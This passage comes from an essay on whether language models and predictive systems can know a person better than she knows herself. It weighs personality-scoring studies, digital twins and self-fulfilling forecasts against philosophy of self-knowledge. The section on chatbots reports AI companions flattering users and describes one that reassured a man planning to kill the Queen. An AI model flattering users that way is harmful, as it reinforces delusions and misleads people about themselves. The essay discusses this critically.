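The Facebook model had to be trained on thousands of scored volunteers before it could predict anyone. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rate a person without any such training. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these models on recordings from more than 160 people. Some had kept short daily video diaries, and others had talked about whatever was on their minds. The researchers had each model read the transcripts and answer personality questions as the speaker would. The models' average scores agreed with the speakers' own ratings better than single models' scores did.

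Journalists disagreed about whether this study had compared AI with friends. Piacente (2026), in *La IA puede predecir tu personalidad mejor que amigos y familiares*, reported that AI can predict personality better than friends and relatives, and that the researchers explicitly compared its accuracy with that of humans. The University of Michigan's press office gave both answers in *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. Near the top, it claimed that the AI scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. Further down, it listed as a limitation that the researchers had not tested AI against the judgments of friends or family.

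The article's abstract explains how both statements came about. Wright and colleagues compared the models' agreement with self-ratings to "established benchmarks", including self-other agreement, the usual correlation between how people rate themselves and how others rate them. The study therefore compared the models with human accuracy, but it did not have the models and a participant's own friends judge the same person. Friends in other studies rated different people, often on different questionnaires, so a small difference between the two figures means little.

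Some of the same researchers applied the method to signs of mental disorder, such as low mood, withdrawal from other people and recklessness. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026), Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues collected one-minute diaries from 108 people for two or three weeks, about 1,800 words per person in total. The average of six models' ratings correlated at 0.42 with people's own daily reports, close to the published averages of 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the patient.

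This figure is about differences between people. Ringwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow changes in one person, such as whether she was more withdrawn on Tuesday than she usually is. For these changes, the average correlation fell to 0.28. A model might therefore be fairly good at telling whether Ruth is sadder than most women her age but poor at telling whether today is one of her worse days, which her friend would probably care about more.

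Other kinds of text give weaker results. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave two models two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. Even after they averaged many ratings, the correlations with self-reports ranged only from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The self-reports may explain part of the shortfall, since the questionnaire had only two questions per trait. Its openness score had a reliability of 0.42, where 1 would mean no random error. The standard correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, would raise 0.31 to about 0.48. That figure is rough because, as Marengo and colleagues acknowledge, reliability is hard to estimate from two questions.

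People also post different things on Facebook than they would write in a diary. Someone describing the most important event of her day is likely to mention what she felt and did, but on Facebook she may share a recipe. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), an AI system interviewed people and could ask follow-up questions when an answer was unclear. Its scores correlated with a questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, compared with 0.25 to 0.40 in the earlier studies of written text that the paper lists. These studies used different models and people, so they don't prove that asking questions caused the higher correlations. But asking also helped the couples who had to predict each other's opinions, because in both cases the person being judged supplied information that the judge was missing.

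### Imitating one particular person

A personality score is only five numbers. Some researchers now try to build a "digital twin", a language model that has detailed information about one person and answers new questions as she would. The best-known attempt began in 2024, and the researchers have since repeated it with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of opinions and circumstances, and played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger.

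The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each person and had it predict answers it had not seen. Two weeks later the participants answered everything again, which showed how consistent their own answers were. Errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
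| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions from a person's age, sex, race and politics were hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer, but the interview helped a great deal. Some of this improvement was simple retrieval, since the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions, even though Park and colleagues had removed overlapping questions. For about four in ten, the model could reason from something in the interview. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A conventional statistical method trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did as well as the best of these simulations,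 scoring 72.6 per cent.

In the games, even the simulations with the most information about a person predicted her choices no better than the average choice did. Park and colleagues found that the simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn the most money. They suggest that an interview may show what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Reports of such work often give a "normalised" accuracy, which divides the model's score by how consistently the person gives the same answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the procedure and reports that another set of twins, Twin-2K-500, had an accuracy of 0.72 before the division and 0.88 after it. Park's first version, in 2024, had a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. A method that ignores the person and always picks the most common answer has a normalised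 accuracy of 75 per cent (59.3 divided by 79.5), so most of the normalised score requires no knowledge of the individual.

A model can agree with a person's answers more often than she agrees with herself. Suppose that Ruth, when asked whether most people can be trusted, would say yes on four days out of five. Two answers she gave on different days would match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicted yes would match her 80 per cent of the time, because it would leave out her changes of mind.

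In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job, and had the twins answer the same questions. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

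The twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, not significantly different, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, because on a short scale even a random guess is seldom far off. The correlations separated these methods more clearly: 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 with demographics, and 0.08 with no personal information. The 500 answers therefore helped the twins predict individuals, but very little. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.20 puts about 56 pairs in a hundred in the right order.

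Park's revised version also reports a much higher correlation, 0.86 for personality traits, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two teams calculate correlations differently. Park correlates across one person's answers to many questions, while Peng correlates across many people's answers to one question. Suppose nearly everyone rates themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. A model that gives everyone those same ratings will get the order of Ruth's traits right and score well by Park's method, even though it can't distinguish Ruth from her neighbour. In Park's data, predictions from demographic facts alone had a correlation of 0.73, although their average error was no better than that of giving everyone the average score.

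The two results still conflict on whether rich information makes a simulation more individual. Peng and colleagues found that twins resembled demographic stereotypes. Park and colleagues found the same for simulations that had only demographic facts, which agreed more often with a generic simulation of nobody in particular than with the person they imitated. Simulations that had interviews and surveys matched the person on 73 per cent of answers and the generic simulation on 64 per cent. The newer model may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Park's survey covered work, religion and politics, which people had just spent two hours discussing, while Peng's studies often used material new to everyone. If so, a twin built from Ruth's interviews should predict her opinions about housing policy well, but be less reliable about how she would respond to a buyer who turns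 out to want to cut down the pear tree.

More text from a person doesn't guarantee a more accurate prediction. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate than the models' default answers, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, their predictions often stayed close to the middle, which keeps the average error low but describes unusual people badly.

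### Groups and individuals

News reports often present success at predicting groups as success at predicting individuals. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* has a headline about AI predicting human thoughts, but the article supports the narrower claim that GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, can anticipate patterns in many people's combined answers. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models beat most laypeople and most academic experts at estimating how answers to one questionnaire item correlate with answers to another. An example is estimating how far people who worry about money also tend to dislike parties, which doesn't require knowing anything about any particular person.

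*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, even though it had no interviews or training records from individuals.

The forecast that gets the most individuals right can be wrong about the total. Suppose that 70 of 100 widows in Ruth's position will keep the house for two years and 30 will sell, and that two companies have no information that distinguishes one widow from another. The first company predicts "keep" for all of them, which is its best strategy for getting individuals right. It is right about 70 widows but predicts no sales. The second picks 30 widows at random and predicts that they will sell. It gets the number of sales exactly right, but it can expect to be right about only 58 widows, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. An estate agent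 planning next year's business would prefer the second forecast, and Ruth's son would prefer the first.

Real simulations show the same trade-off. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still make a population look more uniform than it is. Across five published experiments, their best-informed simulations ranked the sizes of the effects almost correctly (r = 0.92) but typically made them about five times too large. In Peng's studies, the twins' average answer to a question missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would be roughly as inaccurate.

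### Choices in the laboratory

Park's economic games measured what people did with money, but each participant played each game only once or twice. Predictions can be much better when a model has a record of many similar choices the same person made in a row. Marcel Binz and colleagues built a model called Centaur on this principle and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Many of the experiments were gambling, memory or learning tasks in which each participant chose repeatedly.

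The researchers then tested Centaur on participants it had not seen in training. At each step it received the instructions and the participant's choices so far, and assigned probabilities to the next choice. In almost every experiment, it assigned higher probabilities to people's actual choices than did the specialised models psychologists had designed for that task. It also did well on some experiments with new cover stories or altered rules.

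Critics have mostly disputed what this shows about the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven, which suggests that it doesn't remember as people do. When Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the task descriptions and left only the record of choices, Centaur could still predict many of the next choices well. It may therefore have learnt patterns in sequences of choices, such as how often people repeat themselves, without using what the task was about. Whether such systems understand anyone depends partly on a separate question, which is whether a good predictor has to work like the person it predicts.

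A shortcut that works is acceptable if the only aim is prediction, but it may not work outside the laboratory. When someone presses one of two keys 200 times, Centaur has 199 earlier examples of the same decision by the last press. Ruth has never sold a house as a widow, so the company would have to rely on other people's sales and on different decisions of hers, such as how long she kept her old car. It is hard to know in advance which of these resemble the decision about the house.

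### Marking predictions against the subject's own word

Most of the accuracy figures above measure agreement with people's self-ratings. To check whether a judgment of Ruth's character is right, researchers need an independent way to find out what her character is. Psychologists call the choice of this standard the criterion problem. Rau, Grosz and Back (2025), in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, explain why self-ratings are a doubtful standard. The usual questionnaires ask about very general qualities, which people interpret differently. Many of the questions are also flattering or unflattering, so people may distort their answers.

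Suppose Ruth describes herself as decisive, but her friend has watched her take two years to choose a carpet and rates her as indecisive. The usual method compares ratings with self-ratings, so it counts the friend as wrong. It would count a model as right if the model had learnt that people with Ruth's shopping habits call themselves decisive. This is especially worrying for the comparison of Facebook Likes with friends, because the researchers trained the model to predict self-ratings, while the friends may have been trying to describe the person. Some of the model's advantage could come from reproducing people's mistakes about themselves.

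Counting how many judges agree doesn't solve the problem. Youyou and colleagues found that their computer models agreed with each other more than human judges did. The two language models in Marengo's study correlated with each other at between 0.58 and 0.83, though neither agreed nearly as well with the people they were rating. Both models may have detected something real that the questionnaire missed, or their ratings may reflect the same stereotypes about people who post in a certain way. Their agreement can't show which. People's opinions of whether a description fits them are weak evidence too. Participants in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* thought the AI interview and the questionnaire equally accurate, rating each about four out of five, although the scores differed significantly for two of the five traits.

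Rau and colleagues note that researchers very rarely check judgments of people against behaviour, because behaviour takes so much work to record. Their phone app, Who Knows, makes this check in a small way. Users watch a short video of a stranger introducing herself and guess things about her. Some guesses are about whether she answered a trivia question correctly when the researchers interviewed her, and the app scores these against her actual answer, not her opinion of her general knowledge.

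A few of the studies of machines also partly avoid the problem. Youyou and colleagues tested whether each set of personality ratings could predict other facts about the volunteers, including their drug and alcohol use, political attitudes and physical health. The ratings from Likes did better than the friends' ratings, and for some outcomes they did better than the volunteers' own. This is stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.56 because the test allowed the model to beat the self-ratings. But the volunteers reported many of these outcomes. Likes may also predict some outcomes directly, without revealing anything about character. For example, a person who likes the pages of several breweries probably drinks beer.

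Wright and colleagues related their AI scores to people's daily behaviour and mental health. Ringwald and colleagues went a little further, because trainee clinical psychologists had interviewed their participants, and each AI rating was related to problems the interviewers had identified. An interviewer can notice when someone plays down their drinking, but still depends mainly on what that person says, so the interviewer's judgement and the AI's rating share a source.

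The economic games and the Fragile Families Challenge depend less on people's views of themselves. Participants in the games had to divide real money, and the Challenge involved predicting grades, evictions and lost jobs, which are facts about people's lives even if mothers and children may misreport them. Predictions in these two cases were also among the weakest. This may be partly because single choices and rare events are harder to predict than averages over many questions, whether or not they are self-reported. But one would also expect it if models that learn from people's words are best at predicting more of their words. If the company interviewed Ruth for two hours, its model could probably predict how she would answer a survey about moving house. But neither Park's interviews nor the twins' 500 answers give much reason to trust its prediction of whether she would sign the contract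 when the solicitor put it in front of her.

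## Can a predictor know people better than they know themselves?

Ruth may not know what she will do with the contract either. If the company's model predicted it and she didn't, the model would seem to have some knowledge of Ruth that she lacks. Tests that score a model against people's descriptions of themselves can't show that machines know people better than people know themselves, because by that standard nobody can do better than the person herself.

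In 2014 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then working at Google, predicted that Google would have read every email and document a person had ever written, and would know the answer to her question before she asked it. He thought it would know her better than her partner did, and perhaps better than she knew herself. Harari makes the same claim as a warning. In a 2018 conversation for *Wired*, he said that your mother knows you best when you are two and that you soon overtake her, but that companies and governments now compete with you to know you best.

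Liran Razinsky's *Better than they know themselves* collects many statements of this kind and distinguishes several meanings of "better" in them. The company might know something *earlier*, if it can tell in June that Ruth will refuse an offer in October. Its knowledge might be *more complete*, if it has a record of every purchase she made in ten years and she has forgotten most of them. It might be *less biased*, if Ruth remembers being patient about her husband's lateness but her messages from those years are furious. Or it might be *more useful for influencing her*, if the company can tell which photograph of a bungalow would make her ring the estate agent.

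A predictor can be better in one of these ways but not the others. Influence may need very little knowledge. A shopkeeper who puts chocolate next to the till will sell it to people who hadn't meant to buy any, without knowing anything about them. A complete record of Ruth's purchases can still be a biased guide to her life, because it leaves out everything her husband paid for. If Ruth hasn't decided in June, there is no decision yet for her to know, so it isn't obvious that the company knows her decision before she does.

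### What other people judge better

People are often wrong about why they did something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes research that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, in which people chose among identical products and explained their preference by the product's quality, though they seemed to be choosing by position. Wilson later accepted that such results apply only to the unconscious causes of behaviour. But unconscious causes are common enough that Doris (2018), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, treats people's routine mistakes about why they act as a problem for the usual philosophical account of moral responsibility. Ruth may be wrong, for example, when she says she is keeping the house because of the pear tree.

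When people are wrong about themselves, others may be wrong too. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire studied which traits people judge better in themselves and which their friends judge better. She expected friends to have trouble with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, and people to have trouble judging themselves fairly on traits that are very flattering to have, such as intelligence. Her 165 participants rated themselves, and friends and strangers rated them too. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests, so that Vazire could compare the ratings with how they actually behaved.

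People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits. Their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as creativity. Friends, strangers and the people themselves judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well. In an earlier study with Matthias Mehl, Vazire had participants wear a recorder that sampled the sounds of their daily lives. People close to the participants predicted how they would spend their time about as accurately as the participants did.

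This is good evidence that another person can know some things about you better than you do, but it counts against any overall ranking of who knows you best. Ruth's friend may judge better whether Ruth is as shrewd as she thinks, while Ruth knows better how much she worries at night. Vazire's judges were also people, not machines. In the closest result for machines, ratings based on Facebook Likes predicted a few facts about the volunteers better than the volunteers' own ratings did.

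Someone who relies on an outside judge can also lose knowledge she already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, whose therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, though she would have been right about her own attitude if she had not asked him.

### Does understanding yourself change what you are?

Razinsky accepts that algorithms may discover things about people that they have missed, but gives two arguments that this can't amount to knowing them better than they know themselves. The first is that self-understanding is a different kind of thing from a profile. What happens to Ruth matters to her, and she connects it with her memories and fears, so a visit that her phone records as 40 minutes in a garden centre may have been the first time she chose a plant without her husband. She is also both the knower and the person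 known, so thinking about what she is like can change her.

Razinsky applies this to an example of Harari's. Harari realised at 21 that he was gay, and wonders how he had not known earlier. He imagines an algorithm that tracked his eyes on the beach when he was 14, detected that he looked at men, and reached the conclusion seven years before he did. Razinsky replies that the algorithm wouldn't have known what Harari came to know. His coming to understand himself as gay, with whatever resistance or relief that involved, is part of his being gay, and it hadn't happened yet when he was 14.

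This is convincing about some facts and not others. Being a man who thinks of himself as gay, and lives accordingly, depends on self-understanding, but being attracted to men seems not to. Harari's question about how he could have missed it makes sense only if the attraction was already there, and the algorithm would have detected that attraction. Razinsky doesn't hold that people are whatever they think they are, so he needs some way to tell the two sorts of fact apart. Ruth, for example, was avoiding the bedroom before she noticed that she did. But if she comes to see staying in the house as a way of being loyal to her husband, that loyalty may not have existed before she saw it that way.

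Different kinds of knowledge can sometimes still be compared. An X-ray of a leg is nothing like the feeling of having hurt it, but it is a better guide to whether the bone is broken. Ruth's bank statements don't contain her sadness, but they may well be better evidence than her own impression of whether she spends more when she is sad. The argument that Ruth's knowledge of herself differs in kind from what others know about her also applies to her friend, so it gives no special reason to think less of machines.

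### Does correcting someone's view of herself miss the person?

Razinsky's second argument starts from the failures of self-knowledge that seemed to support the other side. Each person overlooks some things and exaggerates others in her own way. On the psychoanalytic view Razinsky draws on, people also try not to know certain things about themselves. These failures are part of who they are, so an algorithm that bypasses them to get at the truth leaves out the person. It knows her less as it comes closer to complete knowledge.

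One example is a man whose friends all know that he has outbursts of rage and what sets them off, while he hardly admits to having a temper. His denial is as much a part of him as the rage. Another is a narcissist whose colleagues recognise his narcissism. Razinsky suggests that he can't see it himself because his high opinion of himself protects him from feeling worthless. A third comes from *Total Recall* (2009), in which Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell propose recording everything a person sees, hears and does, to replace faulty memory. Razinsky objects that such an archive gives every moment equal weight. Ruth remembers the afternoon her husband planted the pear tree and has forgotten many others, so a record that treats them all alike isn't her memory of the marriage.

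These examples show that someone who knew about the man's rage but not his denial would have missed something important. But that person lacks a further fact about him, which his friends may well have. Knowing about somebody's blind spot doesn't require sharing it. Even the archive could be improved by adding a record of which afternoons Ruth talks about. So the examples support the conclusion that a good account of a person must include her mistakes about herself, but they don't show that a fuller account is bound to be worse.

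The stronger conclusion would also have odd results. Suppose Ruth says she isn't angry with her husband, and her friend answers, "You are. You've slammed every drawer in this kitchen." If the friend is right, it would be perverse to conclude that noticing the anger made her know Ruth less well. And if Ruth thinks it over and agrees, she has surely come to know herself better. An argument that counted every correction of self-deception as a failure to know the person would rule out much of what people value in friends and psychoanalysts.

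Razinsky could answer that the friend doesn't bypass Ruth's denial, since she raises it with Ruth and can see why Ruth might want to think otherwise. The philosopher Casey Doyle's account of *first-person authority*, in *There's Something About Authority*, helps make this more exact. First-person authority is the special standing we normally give to people's statements about their own minds. When someone says what she is consciously thinking or feeling now, we presume that it is true, and anyone who wants to overrule her must be able to explain what led her astray. The friend can explain that Ruth calls her anger tiredness because her mother taught her that nobody should be angry with the dead. A model's estimate of a 0.8 probability that Ruth is angry, based on her messages becoming shorter, doesn't include such an explanation.

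This keeps what is right in the second argument while still allowing others to correct a person's self-deception. But it sets a standard that a machine might one day meet. A system that could both detect Ruth's anger and explain how she came to mistake it for tiredness would have taken account of her failure to know herself.

### What a profile can add

Most profiles contain little that would surprise the people they describe. Leuenberger (2024) points out in *Track Thyself?* that companies build them to learn customers' politics, religion and hobbies, which the customers already know. Many people also give false information to protect their privacy. Leuenberger concludes that such profiles probably add less to self-knowledge than honest introspection or a talk with a friend would. She is more hopeful about simple devices that measure heart rate or sleep, though she warns that an exact figure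 isn't always accurate. A device might show that Ruth's stress rose by 23 per cent in 20 minutes and still be less accurate than her own remark that the solicitor's call made her a bit nervous.

Some records tell people something new about themselves. Leuenberger mentions a man who rereads his old text messages and realises that he comes across as aloof. He already had all the facts, but he had never seen them together from the point of view of the people he was texting.

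Leuenberger calls this *impersonal* self-knowledge, because he has learnt about himself as he might learn about anyone else. She contrasts it with *critical* self-knowledge, which people gain by working out what they have reason to believe or want. A sleep tracker can show Ruth that she was awake at four, but it can't settle whether she wants to go on living in that house. Leuenberger thinks it is harder for people to judge what such information should mean to them when the methods that produced it are hidden. She also describes *relational* self-knowledge, which is knowing how other people and institutions classify you and what they will let you do as a result. A profile can be useful to Ruth in this way even if it is wrong about her.

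### "What will I do?" and "What shall I do?"

The idea of critical self-knowledge owes much to Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Moran builds on a remark by Gareth Evans about beliefs. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and treaties rather than search your mind for a belief. You would do the same if they asked whether there will be one. By making up your mind about the war, you become able to say what you believe.

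Moran thinks something similar is true of intentions. Ruth can ask "What will I do about the house?" as the company might ask it, and look for evidence. She has lived there since 1984, she puts things off, and she has already cancelled two appointments with the estate agent. Or she can ask "What shall I do about the house?", and then she has to think about the stairs, the heating, and whether she would be lonely by the sea. When she has answered the second question, she can normally answer the first as well, so if she has decided to sell, she can say that she will.

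*Agentialism* is the view that first-person authority comes from this ability to make up one's own mind, and not from being well placed to observe it. Moran illustrates the difference with a woman whose analyst has convinced her that she feels betrayed by her brother. Her belief is true, and she may have excellent evidence for it and hold it firmly. But if she considers what her brother did and can't see it as a betrayal, she knows about her feeling only as she might know about somebody else's.

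Nishi Shah and David Velleman objected in 2005 that considering a question afresh may give you a new belief rather than reveal the one you already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection. Knowledge usually depends on the thing known, as my knowledge of where my dog is depends on where he is. Agentialists appeal instead to our control over the thing known, and they need to explain why that should count as knowledge. Victoria McGeer suggests part of an answer, which is that people are often excellent predictors of their own behaviour because they can make their predictions come true. If Ruth tells her friend that she means to sell, she commits herself to doing so, and that gives the friend a reason to expect a sale.

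Agentialism covers only what people can settle by thinking about reasons. Ruth can't make herself less anxious or more creative by concluding that it would be a good idea. The view therefore doesn't conflict with Vazire's results, which were about traits. A predictor could know Ruth's traits better than she does but still couldn't replace her in deciding what to do. Doyle himself, in *Knowing Your Mind by Making Up Your Mind Without Changing Your Mind*, finds it plausible that a realistic account of self-knowledge will have both an active and a passive side.

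### Ruth hears the forecast

Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, said in 2010 that most people want Google to tell them what to do next, not to answer their questions. Suppose someone at the company calls Ruth and tells her that she might as well refuse the offer now, because the model gives a 0.9 probability that she will.

Ruth has been listing reasons for and against selling. The pear tree, the neighbours and the desk count against it, and the stairs and the heating bill count in favour. The forecast doesn't belong on either side. The pear tree is a reason to refuse, but the fact that she will probably refuse is not. If she refused only because the company expected it, she wouldn't have found a reason to stay. If she adopts the forecast as her answer, she has stopped deciding rather than decided more quickly. If she then lets the offer lapse, the model's prediction will be correct, but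 she will have had no reasons of her own for refusing.

Other forecasts could belong on the list. If the company had good evidence that widows like Ruth tend to regret selling in the first year, that would be a reason to wait. The forecast of her refusal may also be worth investigating. If she asked what in her messages made a refusal so likely, she might discover that she has mentioned the desk 30 times and the stairs once. She would then have to think about the desk rather than the 0.9.

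In *Listening to algorithms* (2024), Doyle tries to explain why it feels wrong to hand an inquiry into one's own mind to an AI system, and compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both settings, people feel entitled to be an exception to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence. A standard puzzle about legal proof shows why that feeling is hard to dismiss. Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one held back. The probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.99, but most people think a court shouldn't convict him on that basis. The evidence would be the same if he were the innocent one.

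Ruth could make a similar complaint, since the model might have given the same 0.9 if she were one of the ten in a hundred who sell. However, all hundred widows could say this, and ninety of them will refuse. If each claimed that she would probably be an exception, most of them would be wrong. Doyle thinks agentialism makes better sense of the entitlement. The prisoner's guilt is already a fact, whatever he thinks about it, but whether Ruth intends to sell is for her to settle. She can accept that the company's figure is reasonable for an outsider to use and still refuse to let it decide a question she is still considering.

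### The smoker

This attitude is harder to defend in someone who has failed before. Ruth's brother took up smoking again after his wife died, and he has tried to stop eight times in six years. None of the attempts lasted three months. On Sunday he tells Ruth that he is stopping for good. If he asks only "What shall I do?", the answer is easy, because he has every reason to stop. But he had every reason to stop the other eight times, and a model's estimate that he has a 5 per cent chance of lasting the year seems to reflect evidence that he is ignoring.

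He could miss it because the risk on any one day is small. Suppose that he has a 99 per cent chance of not smoking on any given day, whatever happened the day before. His chance of getting through a year without smoking is then 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 2.6 per cent. Every morning he can find his resolution firm and be right to expect to keep it that day. He can learn only from the record that he is likely to smoke before the year ends. Ruth's case is easier in this respect because she needs to sign the contract only once.

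Berislav Marušić discusses resolutions like this in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). If the brother believes that he will stop, he seems to believe it against the evidence. If he believes that he probably won't, he can't sincerely tell Ruth that he will. Marušić rejects the solution of promising only to try. Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, he argues that we can decide what to do when it is up to us, and that the reasons that make a decision rational differ from those that make a prediction rational. If stopping matters enough to the brother, he can rationally believe that he will stop, even though an observer with the same evidence should doubt it.

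Addiction makes it unclear how far stopping is "up to" the smoker, and the brother's eight failures are also evidence about that. He can't dismiss that record by assuming that he is free to stop. If willpower alone has never been enough, he may not be able to carry out a decision to stop by willpower.

He also has reason to heed the forecast when he decides *how* to stop. Because of it, he should throw away the packet in the car, see a doctor about nicotine patches, and avoid the pub for the summer. He should also consider it before letting other people rely on his quitting, such as a surgeon who will operate only on a patient who has given up. None of this requires him to think of himself as a man who will be smoking next year, and the forecast would mislead him only if he took it as permission to smoke. He uses it to judge how difficult stopping will be and then acts to reduce the difficulty,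 which gives him better grounds for believing that this attempt will go differently.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If the brother heeds the forecast and takes these precautions, he may make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economics, asked whether anyone could publish an accurate prediction about people who would react to it. Let p be the probability of refusal that the company announces to Ruth, and f(p) the probability that she will refuse once she has heard it. The announcement is accurate if f(p) = p. Their mathematics shows that at least one accurate announcement exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Which announcements are accurate depends on how she reacts.

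| Ruth's reaction | f(p) | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the forecast | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She resists it somewhat | 1 − p/2 | About 0.67 |
| She does the opposite of what the company expects | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| She takes it as an insight into herself | p | All of them |

In the second row, the company makes its forecast wrong by telling Ruth. If it tells her 0.9, the probability of a refusal falls to 0.55. In the third row, her reaction changes abruptly at a certain forecast value, so no forecast the company could tell her would be accurate. The company can avoid both problems by keeping the forecast from her. The forecast may then be excellent, but Ruth is the only person who can't use it.

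The last row is a problem for anyone who takes accuracy as proof of knowledge. Ruth might believe that the model knows her better than she knows herself, and act on whatever it tells her. The company's predictions would then be well calibrated even if it picked the number at random and knew nothing about her except that she is suggestible.

Forecasts can also change what people do without their ever hearing them. Suppose the company sells its prediction to local estate agents, who stop writing to Ruth because they expect her not to sell. She never hears about the flat near her daughter that might have tempted her, and she stays. Razinsky notes that predictive systems narrow people's options in this way, which makes people more likely to act as predicted. The same thing happens with higher stakes when employers and courts use profiles to decide which applicants to interview and which defendants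 to release. Leuenberger's relational self-knowledge matters here. If Ruth learnt that the agents saw her as someone who won't move, she would know why nobody had written, and she could ring them.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses this subject in *Prophecy*, a 2026 book about prediction and power from the ancient oracles to AI. NPR's *The risks of relying on AI to predict human behavior* (2026) describes her concern as what happens when predictions start shaping the world they foretell. This reverses the usual worry, such as Harari's, that companies and governments will first come to know people and then use that knowledge to influence them. The estate agents already have some power over what Ruth is offered, and their use of it helps make the company's forecast look like knowledge.

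### Telling one's story to a chatbot

A chatbot can influence Ruth more gently, by helping her to describe herself. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that people often work out the story of their lives by telling it to others. Osler's sister would agree if Osler called herself a bossy older sister, but would doubt her if she claimed to be a quiet one. Osler says this kind of check is especially useful from people, such as sisters, who seem to know us better than we know ourselves, a phrase that Kurzweil applied to Google.

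Devices already contribute to the stories people tell about their lives. A phone can gather photographs of family Christmases and set them to sentimental music, which suggests a loving family and leaves out the quarrels nobody photographed. A mood tracker might show someone who is depressed that their last depression passed after a few weeks. But a long record of unhappiness might make it harder for someone who has recovered to think of herself as happy.

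Chatbots go further because they answer. Osler thinks people may give too much weight to a chatbot's interpretation of their lives, since it talks like a companion but seems as impartial as an instrument. She also worries that people have too much control over what it tells them, because companies design chatbots to be agreeable. Her extreme example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed he was a trained assassin and went to Windsor in 2021 to kill the Queen. His chatbot companion had reassured him about his abilities. He was later diagnosed with psychosis. Most users are in no such danger, but a chatbot's agreement can mislead anyone about smaller things.

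Suppose Ruth tells her chatbot that she has always wanted to live by the sea. It replies that this sounds like a lifelong dream, and it mentions the dream again the following week. By then she has begun telling other people, and if McGeer is right, each time she does so she commits herself a little further to acting like someone who wants to live by the sea. When she tells her friend, the friend asks whether she has forgotten the fortnight in Whitby, when she complained about the gulls every morning and wanted to go home early.

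## Do machine systems have only predictive knowledge of people?

The chatbot could have brought up Whitby too, if Ruth had told it about the gulls and the company had designed it to disagree with her more often. Many people would still say it doesn't know her and only predicts which words will suit the conversation. They give four main reasons: machines feel nothing, they match patterns without understanding anything, they can't relate to a person as a "you", and nothing matters to them.

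If a machine knows even one fact about Ruth, such as that she is a widow, then its knowledge of her is not only predictive. The answer may differ between the company's statistical model and the chatbot, which runs on a large language model.

### Whether machines feel anything

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could feel "grief when its valves fuse". Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, quote him as an early example of the view that understanding requires consciousness. Applied to Ruth, the argument is that knowing her requires having experiences, and machines have none, so they don't know her. It is most convincing about knowing what her grief is like, which facts about her behaviour don't seem to reveal.

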